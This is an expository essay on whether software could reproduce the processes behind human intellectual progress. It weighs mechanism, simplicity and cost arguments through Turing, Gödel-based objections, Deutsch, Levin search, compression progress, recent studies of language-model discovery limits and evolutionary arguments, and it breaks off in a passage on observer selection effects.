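# Could Software Reproduce the Processes Behind Human Intellectual Progress?

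## The claim and what would count for or against it

Intellectual progress is the growth, over generations, of knowledge that people can use and pass on. Examples include farming, algebra, the germ theory of disease and the transistor. According to one argument about artificial intelligence (AI), people make this progress by trying variations on what they already know, keeping the ones that work and teaching them to others, and each step is simple enough for a machine to carry out. If so, the right software could make knowledge grow in the same way.

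The idea is about as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report published only after his death, the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. Langdon's summary in a bibliography of genetic programming lists three: intellectual search, cultural search, and the "genetical" search in which evolution tries out combinations of genes with survival as the test. Later writers took up separate parts of the idea, but none set out the whole argument in a form that the others adopted, so its parts come from philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists who were often working on different problems.

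### Four levels of progress

Growth need not mean adding new truths to old ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress*, the philosophers Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn both denied that science works this way, since new theories often reject or reinterpret earlier results. Popper thought that successive theories could come nearer to the truth, while Kuhn measured progress by the problems a theory can solve. Defining progress by use and transmission does not settle their disagreement. Eighteenth-century chemists who gave up the theory of phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, ended up able to do more chemistry, which counts as growth on either view.

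This growth depends on processes at four levels. Evolution supplied the ability to learn, which each child inherits. Individuals use what they have learned to work on problems. People pass results to one another through talk, imitation, schooling and print. Institutions such as universities, journals and funding bodies affect who works on what and which results people trust.

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity needed all four. He had a brain that evolution had shaped long before physics existed, he thought for years about gravity and falling bodies, he learned the geometry he needed with the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann, and universities paid him. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein could not have derived the theory if he had had to farm or hunt to survive, even with every earlier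 scientific text at hand.

The same report maps three kinds of human evolution onto software. Genetic evolution corresponds to changes in a system's code and hardware, cultural evolution to the papers, proofs, tools and data that one system leaves for the next, and cooperative evolution to division of labour among many systems. The match is weakest for cooperative evolution. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's AI systems often specialise only superficially, and that groups of them often gain by working in parallel, with little of the difference in expertise found between a chemist and a statistician.

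### What "mechanical" and "simple" mean

Logicians use "mechanical" in a narrower sense than everyday speech, where it means dull. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is mechanical, or "effective", if it meets four conditions. It must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, and it must give the desired result in a finite number of steps if followed without error. A person with only pencil and paper must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, and must need no insight, intuition or ingenuity to do so.

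Long multiplication is a familiar example. To multiply 47 by 36, a pupil takes 6 times 7, which is 42, writes the 2 and carries the 4. She then takes 6 times 4, adds the carried 4 and writes 28, so the first row reads 282. The same steps with the 3, shifted one place to the left, give 1,410, and the two rows add up to 1,692. The pupil needs to have memorised the single-digit products and a rule for carrying, but she doesn't need to understand why the method works or see where the whole calculation is going.

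In 1936 Turing replaced this rough notion with an exact one. He described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules. The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent definition. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a machine like Turing's can carry out every method that is mechanical in the logicians' sense. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary computer is a machine of this kind. So if some human activity is mechanical, there is a program for it.

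Natural selection only partly fits the definition of a mechanical method. Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes*, a column on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book about Darwin, reduces the theory to heredity, variation and selection. Offspring resemble their parents, they differ a little from one another, and only some survive, so the inherited traits that helped the survivors become more common. A clerk could follow that rule on paper for an imaginary population with no more insight than the pupil needs. But the rule doesn't guarantee any particular result, so it fails the condition that a mechanical method must deliver what its user wanted.

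The argument about progress therefore needs a looser sense of "mechanical", in which every step follows a rule and no step needs insight into the whole. The steps can involve chance, as genetic mutation does, because a program can draw random numbers. But the Church–Turing thesis covers only what a person could do by rote with pencil and paper, so it does not settle whether a program can also reproduce everything that goes on in a brain or a laboratory.

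A process is simple if it has a short description, however complicated its products are. Natural selection can be described in a couple of sentences, and Dennett (1995), in *Evolution as Algorithm*, credits it with "all the intelligence that exists". A process can also be mechanical without being simple. Looking up products in a printed table of every pair of numbers up to a million would be perfectly mechanical, but not simple, because the table would have a trillion entries.

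The rule of natural selection is short, but it ran on a whole planet, with its chemistry and climate, for several billion years. Much of the complexity of what it produced came from the surroundings and the running time, which a two-sentence statement of the rule leaves out. Anyone who wants to copy a simple process in software has to supply a substitute for both.

### The three premises

With those terms the argument runs as follows.

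1. The mechanism premise: intellectual progress comes entirely from mechanical processes.
2. The simplicity premise: those processes have short descriptions.
3. The cost premise: software can run those processes with the computing power and data that people can supply.
4. The conclusion: the right software could make knowledge grow as it has grown among people.

Dennett gives the broadest defence of the mechanism premise. He sets it against John Locke, who argued in 1690 that unthinking matter could no more produce thought than nothing could produce matter. Dennett says Darwin destroyed that argument by showing how a process without any intelligence could produce intelligent creatures. He uses "skyhook" for a supposed mind-first power that mindless processes did not produce, and "crane" for a product of the design process that speeds it up. He says people looking for skyhooks have repeatedly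 found cranes. His three-page argument is philosophical and includes no experiment. It bears most directly on where minds came from, so a critic could accept it and still ask whether a mind, once it exists, works by rules at every step.

Other writers have made that second claim. The psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as blind variation followed by selective retention. In a 1987 book, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues treated scientific discovery as the same general kind of information processing as ordinary problem solving. Thagard wrote in *Computerized Creativity*, a review of the book, that for them there is "nothing mysterious about creativity". He opened the review with the objection they faced, that a computer may play chess but will never do anything as creative as discovering the theory of relativity.

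Suppose that nearly all the work of science followed rules, but one step, such as deciding which question is worth working on, did not. Software could then do most of the work, and people would do the remaining step. Knowledge might grow very fast under that arrangement, but the conclusion would still be false because it includes the word "entirely".

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who spent years studying how short rules can generate elaborate patterns, gives the plainest statement of the simplicity premise. In *A New Kind of Science*, he reports a "strong suspicion" that rather simple rules will be enough for most of the core processes of human-like thinking. He extends this suspicion from simple systems to minds by analogy. He adds that these processes would probably not produce recognisably human thinking unless the system had also built up a human-like base of experience.

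The computer scientist Richard Sutton reached a similar position from the history of his own field. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers should stop building their own ideas about space, objects or symmetry into AI systems, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex. They should build in only general methods that can find and capture that complexity, and he names search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit. On this account, the complexity lies in the world, and a short procedure can capture it. That supports the simplicity premise, but it also makes the argument depend more on the cost premise, because capturing the complexity takes data and computation. Levin search, which divides running time among all possible programs, is an extreme theoretical example of this trade-off, since it is very short to describe but needs far too much computation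 to be practical for most problems.

Whether this is affordable depends partly on how fast computing resources grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. Together these multiply to roughly 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". But research gets harder as a field matures. They cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues argue that a little more than one year of tenfold growth would make it possible to run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money.

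That reply assumes artificial researchers as capable as human ones, which is much of what the argument is supposed to establish. It also covers only the thinking. Genewein and colleagues grant that software would still have to run experiments, and faster thinking doesn't speed up chemical reactions.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), a preprint by a lawyer in New Delhi, argues that general intelligence depends on conditions at four levels, computational, evolutionary, legal and economic, and that none of these reduces to another. Bakshi borrows from the philosopher Jerry Fodor the point that a thing described at a higher level can exist in many lower-level forms, as money can be coins or entries in a ledger. This is a weak objection to the mechanism premise, because every payment could follow rules whether or not money can be defined in physical terms, and if institutions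 can exist in many forms, software might be one of them. It is a stronger objection to the common assumption that a program that matches an individual scientist also matches a scientific community. The premises have to hold at all four levels for the conclusion to follow.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Its predictions depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the automatic procedure that gradually changes those numbers to improve the predictions. Most language models are trained on an enormous body of human writing. In reinforcement learning, the program makes many attempts, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. An evaluator can be anything that judges a candidate, such as a proof checker, an experiment or a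 human reader. An agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that acts in a loop. It takes a step such as running code or searching a database, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next step.

The conclusion comes in three strengths, and people often argue past each other by defending one and attacking another.

The in-principle version of the claim is that some program could make knowledge grow as people have. It requires the mechanism premise and the assumption that a computer can reproduce the processes behind human intellectual progress. It sets no limit on the program's size or running time, so it could be true but of no practical interest.

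The head-start version of the claim is that an affordable program could reproduce these processes if it begins from human writing. Language models test this version. Such a program starts with the concepts, notations and methods that people took millennia to work out, and it is an open question whether it can make further progress from there.

In the from-scratch version of the claim, an affordable program would have to make knowledge grow without any human writing to learn from, as people once did. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, did something similar in chess, shogi and Go, reaching superhuman strength by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. But the rules of a board game determine who has won immediately and with almost no computation, and very little of science has an evaluator like that.

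Genewein and colleagues describe a thought experiment that falls between the head-start and from-scratch versions. A modern language model learns from as much text as today's models do, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They find it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on. They connect this to what they call the abstraction barrier, co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that systems that learn mainly from human abstractions may be unable to form new ones from raw data.

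Their verdict concerns an experiment they did not run, and the comparison is a little unfair. No person living in 1600 could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. It took three centuries, many people, and telescopes and laboratories. A fairer test would let the software make observations, keep its results and build on them over many rounds. The authors come close to agreeing, since they name interactive learning and reinforcement learning as a possible way past the barrier. Researchers have since built a version of the experiment, in which a model trained only on text from before Einstein's papers has to work out relativity.

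### Process and product

A language model that writes out a correct proof of Pythagoras's theorem may only be giving access to what people have already discovered, as a library does, but more conveniently. Sutton made this distinction in his *bitter lesson* essay, where he asked for agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Bakshi applies it to current systems, arguing that they have the products of cultural transmission without the process that made them.

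It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system remembered a correct answer or reasoned its way to it, and telling the difference requires knowing what the system had already seen. A discoverer can still use earlier work, as Newton used Euclid's geometry without reinventing it. In the process behind intellectual progress, a system adds something, and the next addition builds on it. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture when it has gone on for so long that no individual could have invented the result alone.

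Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Intelligence for Scientific Discovery*, a review of AI systems for science, turn that into something an engineer could check. Much software already works by variation and selection, producing many candidates and keeping those that pass a test. Usually it works on one problem defined in advance and keeps mainly the successful candidates. Cumulative discovery, in their account, also requires the system to keep its failed trials, the ancestry of its candidates and its experimental records, and to use them on different problems later. A program that finds an excellent new molecule but carries nothing over to its next search has imitated only one step of the process.

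Software might also add to knowledge in a different way than people do. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a growing body of theory that treats AI systems less as humanlike minds than as a distinct cultural force, with their own biases in what they explore and pass on. If that is right, a series of machine discoveries would show that some mechanical process can produce knowledge, but it would be weaker evidence that people had been following such a process.

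The table gives, for each premise, one finding that would support it and one that would undermine it.

| Premise | A finding that would support it | A finding that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A program makes a discovery that experts had put down to human insight, and its records show which rule produced each step | A person reliably answers a class of questions that no program can answer |
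| Simplicity | One short learning procedure, without changes, adds to knowledge in many unrelated fields | Every field needs its own long list of hand-written rules, and gains stop when programmers stop adding to the list |
| Cost | Software goes on producing results that others build on, at a level or falling price per result | The price per result rises faster than computing gets cheaper, or the necessary data come only from slow physical experiments |

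These findings differ in strength. A program's failure is almost no evidence against the mechanism premise, because some other program might succeed, whereas a single person of the kind in the top right-hand cell would refute it. The simplicity premise is harder to judge, because people can disagree about what counts as short, and a short procedure that learns from all of human writing has absorbed a great deal that its description leaves out. The cost premise is the easiest of the three to measure, but it is also the one whose answer could change from year to year.

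## What the theory of computation allows, and at what cost

The Church–Turing thesis doesn't prove the in-principle version of the claim, because it is only about rote methods. Its converse doesn't prove it either, since it is only the claim that a person can work through any Turing machine's program by rote, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

Defenders of computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, tend to imply that mathematicians have proved it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) objects that neither the definition of computation nor the Church–Turing thesis proves it. He is right about the logic, so although computationalism may be true, its support has to come from somewhere else.

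### From rote methods to brains and laboratories

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, argues from physics that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program with every cognitive ability that people have, must be possible. In an essay published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he writes that, given enough time and memory, some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate, in as fine detail as anyone likes, everything that the laws of physics require objects to do. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do whatever a brain does, including make discoveries.

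The argument relies on the known laws of physics, which are incomplete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* treats it as an open question whether all physical computation is equivalent to a Turing machine's. Some theorists think nature permits hypercomputation, a physical process that computes something no Turing machine can, but nobody has built a device that does this. A quantum computer would not qualify, because an ordinary computer can reproduce anything it does, though far more slowly. Quantum effects in the brain would therefore make emulation slower but not impossible. Deutsch says that he and most researchers in his field doubt that the brain's special abilities depend on quantum computation.

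Reproducing a discovery can take more than emulating the discoverer's brain. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, in Ernest Rutherford's Manchester laboratory, fired alpha particles at gold foil and found that a few bounced back. From this, Rutherford worked out that atoms have a tiny, dense nucleus. If a program emulated Rutherford's brain perfectly, but inside an emulated laboratory built from the physics of 1908, the particles would pass through the foil because nobody would have put a nucleus in it. Such a laboratory can reveal unnoticed consequences of the laws its programmers wrote down, but it cannot reveal a law they left out.

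So outside mathematics, software that discovers things needs instruments that interact with the physical world. This doesn't affect the mechanism premise, since instruments follow physical laws as much as brains do, but it adds experiments to the resources required.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The mechanism premise would be false if people could reliably answer a kind of question that no program can. The philosopher John Lucas claimed in 1961 to have found one, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books.

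They start from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a program can list everything the system proves. For any formal system F that includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence about numbers, G(F), which amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), F would have proved something false. So if F proves only truths, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true.

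Lucas argues that if his mind were a machine, the arithmetic he could produce would match some formal system F. He claims he can see that G(F) is true, though F cannot prove it, so he is not that machine. He applies the same reasoning to any proposed machine.

One of the questionable premises is that a mind corresponds to a formal system at all. Real mathematicians make mistakes and withdraw them, and a program that did the same would sometimes assert falsehoods, so Gödel's theorem would not apply to it. Lucas assumes an idealised mathematician who never errs, and it isn't obvious that we can learn much about real mathematicians from an idealised one.

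Another premise is that F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel showed that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional itself. Lucas can outdo the machine only if he knows that F is consistent, and he would have to know this about a system complicated enough to match a whole mind. People have been wrong about much smaller systems. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a handful of logical axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them.

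Lucas's argument also requires him to know which system he is. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that a person could be a machine and never be able to find out which one, in which case Lucas would have no particular G(F) to inspect. It is also doubtful that being unable to assert one true sentence makes a reasoner inferior. C. H. Whiteley's example was "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this doesn't show that Lucas is a machine or that other people are more than machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* lists these among the main objections.

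Penrose's later version tries to avoid having to know which system one is. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* reproduces it as follows. Suppose that some system F captures all my reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning that I accept only truths, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, is then also sound. I therefore know that its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true. But by Gödel's theorem F′ cannot prove G(F′), so F does not capture all my reasoning.

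The problem is the assumption "I know that I am sound". The philosopher David Chalmers showed that it leads to a contradiction even without assuming that I am a machine. If I accept the sentence "I will never accept this sentence", it is false, and I am not sound. Since I know that I am sound, I know that I won't accept it. But knowing that is the same as accepting the sentence. Because this contradiction arises whether or not I am a machine, it can't show that I am not one. Gödel thought that his theorems alone did not refute mechanism, and after sixty years of attempts that still looks right.

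### The argument from complexity

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that the brain is too complex for anyone to copy. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, lays out their argument in eight steps, which depend mostly on three claims. The first is that the brain is a complex system. The second is that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. The third is that it is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in that way.

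In the technical sense used here, a complex system's behaviour depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and averaging over time or space loses information about the system. Turbulent water is one of the simplest examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that no predictive model will fit the data such systems produce, and that even an approximate model drifts away from reality exponentially fast.

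William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replies that the book sometimes uses "impossible" to mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, and sometimes to mean that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the stronger meaning and compare it to the halting problem, Turing's proof that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But they give no proof of their own claim. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come. Rapaport answers that physicists could have argued the same way about motion just before Newton and Leibniz developed calculus. He adds that a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite describes such systems as "algorithmic".

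He also rejects the idea that intelligence requires a copy of the brain. He uses "emulate" to mean reproducing how something works inside, and "simulate" to mean just producing the same outputs from the same inputs. He argues that AGI needs only a simulation within the range of human ability. People act on partial and faulty models of the world, so an artificial system should be able to do so too.

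Rapaport regards the point about exponential drift as their nearest approach to a logical argument. Weather forecasts drift in the same way. A forecast for three weeks from now is nearly worthless, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow until they overwhelm it. But a weather model run for a simulated year still produces storms, seasons and trade winds, even though it no longer tracks the actual weather. Similarly, an emulation of a particular mathematician would soon stop having the thoughts she has, but for the argument about progress it would be enough if it kept thinking like a mathematician.

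Some of the book's evidence is also out of date. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Language models trained on human text still fail in some conversations, but they handle a vast range of them. The argument keeps some force against the cost premise, because any software that studies complex systems such as turbulence, ecosystems or economies often has to observe them when it cannot calculate what they will do.

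### Deutsch's missing program

Deutsch is certain that the software is possible but thinks nobody knows how to write it. In 2012 he wrote that the field had made no progress at all in six decades, and he blamed philosophy. Like Popper, he thinks people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. In his view, updating the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in is not enough, because it can only choose among guesses that somebody has already made.

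*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) describes seeking understanding as a search through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively. Chess programs have the same difficulty, and Deutsch says that every improvement in them since Turing's 1948 design has come from narrowing the search to moves likely to lead to checkmate. This works because checkmate is a fixed objective. Scientists invent and revise their objectives as they work, so nobody knows in advance which ideas are safe to ignore. Deutsch concludes that programmers who want an AGI will have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

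That doesn't follow. Natural selection had a more or less fixed test, leaving descendants. The test had nothing to do with physics, yet selection produced people who choose to do physics. A reader in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don’t have AGI yet* made much the same reply. Deutsch may still be right that a fixed objective is a slow or unreliable way to reach that result, which would be a point about practicality.

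He is surprisingly optimistic that the solution is simple. Humans create explanations and chimpanzees do not, so he reasons that the information for this ability must lie in the relatively small differences between their DNA, and that programmers may be only one idea away from success. Another reader in the forum pointed out that if intelligence needs four ingredients and chimpanzees have three, the DNA difference describes only the fourth, but a programmer must supply all four.

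Deutsch's own account of history also weighs against the idea that the right program would be enough for progress. He thinks people capable of creative thought existed for hundreds of thousands of years during which almost nothing improved, because their cultures trained children out of any wish to innovate. The evidence for that explanation is thin (he infers the oppression from the lack of progress), and small populations might explain the stasis instead. But whatever the cause, people who could do science went a very long time without doing it, so software that merely matches one brain might not make progress either.

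David Deutsch has at least named a result that would persuade him. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Deutsch agreed that it would qualify as AGI. In the version of the test reported in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, the model also explains why it picked the problem. That part matters most to Deutsch because he thinks general intelligence consists mainly in choosing one's own motivations.

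### Trying every program

If nobody knows which program is needed, a computer could in theory try every program. One reader in the forum proposed roughly this, a program that generates random hypotheses and checks them against the data, and said the rest was a matter of efficiency. The mathematician Leonid Levin showed in 1973 how efficient a blind search can be.

Levin's method applies only to problems with an evaluator. It represents programs as bit strings, none of which is the beginning of another, and works in phases.

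1. In phase *k*, the computer runs every program that is at most *k* bits long.
2. A program of *L* bits gets 2^(*k* − *L*) steps, so each extra bit of length halves its share of the time.
3. If a program produces an answer, the evaluator checks it, and the search stops at the first answer that passes.
4. If none passes, the computer moves to phase *k* + 1, which doubles every program's time.

The rule about beginnings guarantees that the shares in phase *k* add up to no more than 2^*k* steps. Suppose the program that solves the problem is *L* bits long and needs *T* steps, including the check. It succeeds in the first phase where its share, 2^(*k* − *L*), is at least *T*, which means 2^*k* is at least 2^*L* × *T*. The limit on steps doubles with each phase, so the limits for all the earlier phases add up to less than the limit for the last one. The total is about 2^*L* × *T* steps, and never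 more than four times that.

The searcher doesn't have to know anything about the winning program. The search is guaranteed to take at most a fixed multiple of that program's running time, however hard the problem is, but the multiple is 2^*L*.

If the winning program is 50 bits long and needs a billion steps, about a second's work for one processor, blind search takes about 2^50, or 10^15, times as many steps. A single processor would need about 36 million years, while one of the largest supercomputers, at around 10^18 steps a second, would need about two weeks. So blind search can find a 50-bit program if the program runs quickly.

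At 300 bits, which is still less than 38 characters of ordinary text, the multiple is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. That is twenty billion times the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The same supercomputer would need about 2 × 10^81 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Even if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it does now, it would take 75 years to make up the difference between 50 bits and 300.

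A very short description can therefore still be infeasible to find. Anyone who defends the cost premise has to explain how the search avoids being blind. There are two well-understood ways to do this, and one is to guess better. Levin's rule gives each program a share of time equal to the probability that coin flips would write it. A language model trained on human code assigns programs very different probabilities. If it writes the right 300-bit program once in a million attempts, the search takes about a million times the program's running time, and the training has in effect supplied about 280 of the 300 bits.

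The other way is to find the program in pieces. Suppose the 300 bits divide into 30 pieces of 10 bits, and a test can confirm each piece before the search moves on to the next. Each piece takes at most 1,024 tries, so the whole program takes at most about 31,000 instead of 10^90. Variation and selection can make progress this way, but only if tests can detect a partial solution. Often no such test exists. For example, half of a theory of gravity may predict no better than no theory.

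### Compression as a measure of progress

Levin left it to the user to supply the evaluator. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed one that would work in any field. He calls it compression progress. A learner keeps a record *h* of everything it has observed, and a compressor *p*, which is a program that stores the record in fewer bits by exploiting patterns in it. Write *C*(*p*, *h*) for the number of bits that *p* needs, counting the compressor itself. When the learner improves its compressor, its reward is the number of bits saved on the same record:

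reward at time *t* + 1 = *C*(*p* at time *t*, *h* up to *t* + 1) − *C*(*p* at time *t* + 1, *h* up to *t* + 1)

Suppose an astronomer has 1,000 recorded positions of a planet, which take 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in total. She finds a rule for the orbit that takes 500 bits to state, and the small errors that remain take 5 bits per position. The record now fits in 5,500 bits, so she has made 14,500 bits of progress. She would make no progress on static on a screen, because no rule shortens it, or on data she already understood perfectly. A learner rewarded for this kind of progress drops both and looks for things it doesn't yet understand but can learn to, which is a simple mechanical rule for choosing problems.

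The theory of discovery as compression answers Deutsch only partly, since the learner's targets change but its objective does not. Tom Zahavy, an AI researcher, has criticised compression as a theory of discovery. The formula also scores a better compressor only once the learner has one, and does not help the learner find it. No program can find the shortest description of every record, and a blind search for a shorter one brings back the factor of 2^*L*.

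### Two proposed limits on language models

Two groups published papers in 2026 on how far language models can go beyond the human writing they start from.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, drawing on an idea of Turing's. The method, Good–Turing estimation, uses the number of things seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If a birdwatcher logs 200 sightings and 10 of the species appear only once, the estimated chance that the next bird will be a new species is 10 out of 200, or 5%.

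In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this to language models. They call a statement that occurs exactly once in the training data a monofact. If the monofact rate is 5%, then about 5% of what the world produces next will be truths that the training data lacks, and a well-calibrated model (one whose probabilities match real frequencies) has to put roughly that much probability on statements it has never seen. They assumed that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, nearly all of the model's new statements will be false, and this is how they explain why models make things up.

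Under those assumptions no learner could ever discover anything. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a frontier, a small set of unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling. Each frontier statement has a probability of being true between α and β. Writing μ for the monofact rate and *D* for the expected probability that the model puts on true frontier statements, they prove a ceiling and a floor:

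*D* ≤ β × (μ + *c* + *s*)

*D* ≥ α × (1 − ρ) × (μ − *c* − *s*′)

Here *c* is the model's calibration error, *s* and *s*′ are corrections that become small with enough training data, and ρ is the share of the model's new statements that are hopeless, meaning they fall outside the frontier. If μ is 0.2, α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5, and the corrections are ignored, between 1% and 10% of the model's output would be discoveries. In the same setting, the number of false frontier claims the model makes per discovery depends on how likely frontier statements are to be true. If each has an even chance, the model makes one false claim per discovery, and if each has a one in a hundred chance, it makes 99.

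They tested the trend by fine-tuning two openly available models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on data in which they controlled the share of rare examples. For materials, they trained on a database snapshot from November 2024 and asked for formulas that first appeared in a snapshot from September 2025. For genetics, the model had to find a single edit to a 200-letter DNA sequence that produces a specified pattern of activity in three kinds of cell. In both fields, the models found more of the right answers as the share of one-off examples rose. For materials, this happened even when they held the variety of the data fixed. Training several times on the same data worsened calibration and flattened the trend, as the theory predicts.

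The experiments support the direction of the effect more than the size of the bounds. Uzunoglu and colleagues concede that α and β are hard to estimate. In the materials test, their "monofacts" are combinations of elements that occur once, which is a looser definition than statements that occur once. Success meant matching a recorded answer, so a new and equally good material would have counted as a failure.

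The theorem holds the training data fixed and limits the probability that a single answer contains a discovery. For a model that can run experiments, this limit mostly affects how many answers it has to test. If the probability is 1%, a thousand answers will contain about ten true ones, perhaps with repeats, and experiments can identify them. Systems that pair models with automatic checkers rely on this. Each result also settles whether a frontier statement is true, so the next round starts from different data.

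Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, claim a much harder limit. They say that a language model cannot reliably do a task if the answer lies outside the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of its points), if the task needs causal reasoning that the model did not absorb as statistical patterns, or if it concerns information from after the training data ends.

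Their test used a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. A language model wrote scripts to generate measurements for it, once given only the circuit parameters and once given the full experimental procedure, and the researchers compared the results with readings from the real circuit. The generated data fit Ohm's law too closely. Resistance in the real readings strayed from the law by a few thousandths of an ohm because meters are noisy, while in the generated data it strayed by about 5 × 10^−17 ohms. When given the full procedure, the model also generated data only below 0.3 volts, missing the range where the diodes take effect.

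This shows that the model was bad at inventing measurements, but a physicist who had to make up readings for an unfamiliar circuit might also do badly. The general limit rests on Kimuya and colleagues' definition, which assumes that a language model can only interpolate. The convex hull is also a poor boundary for what interpolation can reach. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that when data have more than about a hundred dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of the old ones. If they are right, nearly everything a language model does successfully already lies outside the hull. The condition about dates is no better if it means that models can't get later results right, since Uzunoglu and colleagues' models correctly named materials that entered the database after the models' training data ended.

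All three conditions refer to what was in the training data, so they describe a model working from memory. A model that can operate the circuit and read the meter has the measurements, and we can only find out by trying whether it can work out from them what the diodes are doing.

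## Evidence from evolution and the brain

Natural selection produced human intelligence without planning, and several writers have concluded that engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the argument as two premises: evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

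*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) splits this argument into two versions. One takes evolution as evidence about how difficult the problem is, and leaves open how engineers would solve it. In the other, engineers run simulated evolution on fast computers until it produces intelligence. Both versions assume that human intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve.

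Chalmers's first premise is good evidence for the mechanism premise, at least for the ability to learn, because biologists have little doubt that this ability evolved by natural processes. The dispute is over his second premise, which is mostly about how hard it would be for people to reproduce what evolution produced. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman argues that producing intelligence should be no harder for us than it was for evolution, since people have managed fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are hard for evolution to produce. But this upper limit is useful only if we know roughly how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence.

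### Observers always find that they evolved

Bats and dolphins navigate by sonar. If sonar were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one planet in a billion, we would probably be living on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is evidence that sonar isn't that hard to evolve. The same reasoning doesn't work for intelligence, because we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved no matter how unlikely that was.

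Shulman and Bostrom imagine that only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 produces human-level intelligence. That planet's inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced their ancestors, as we do. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain situations contain anyone to observe them.

How much it weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people for heads or a thousand for tails, and you are one of them. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group. Whoever is created will find that they exist, however the coin lands, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers, so tails is a hundred times as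 likely as heads.

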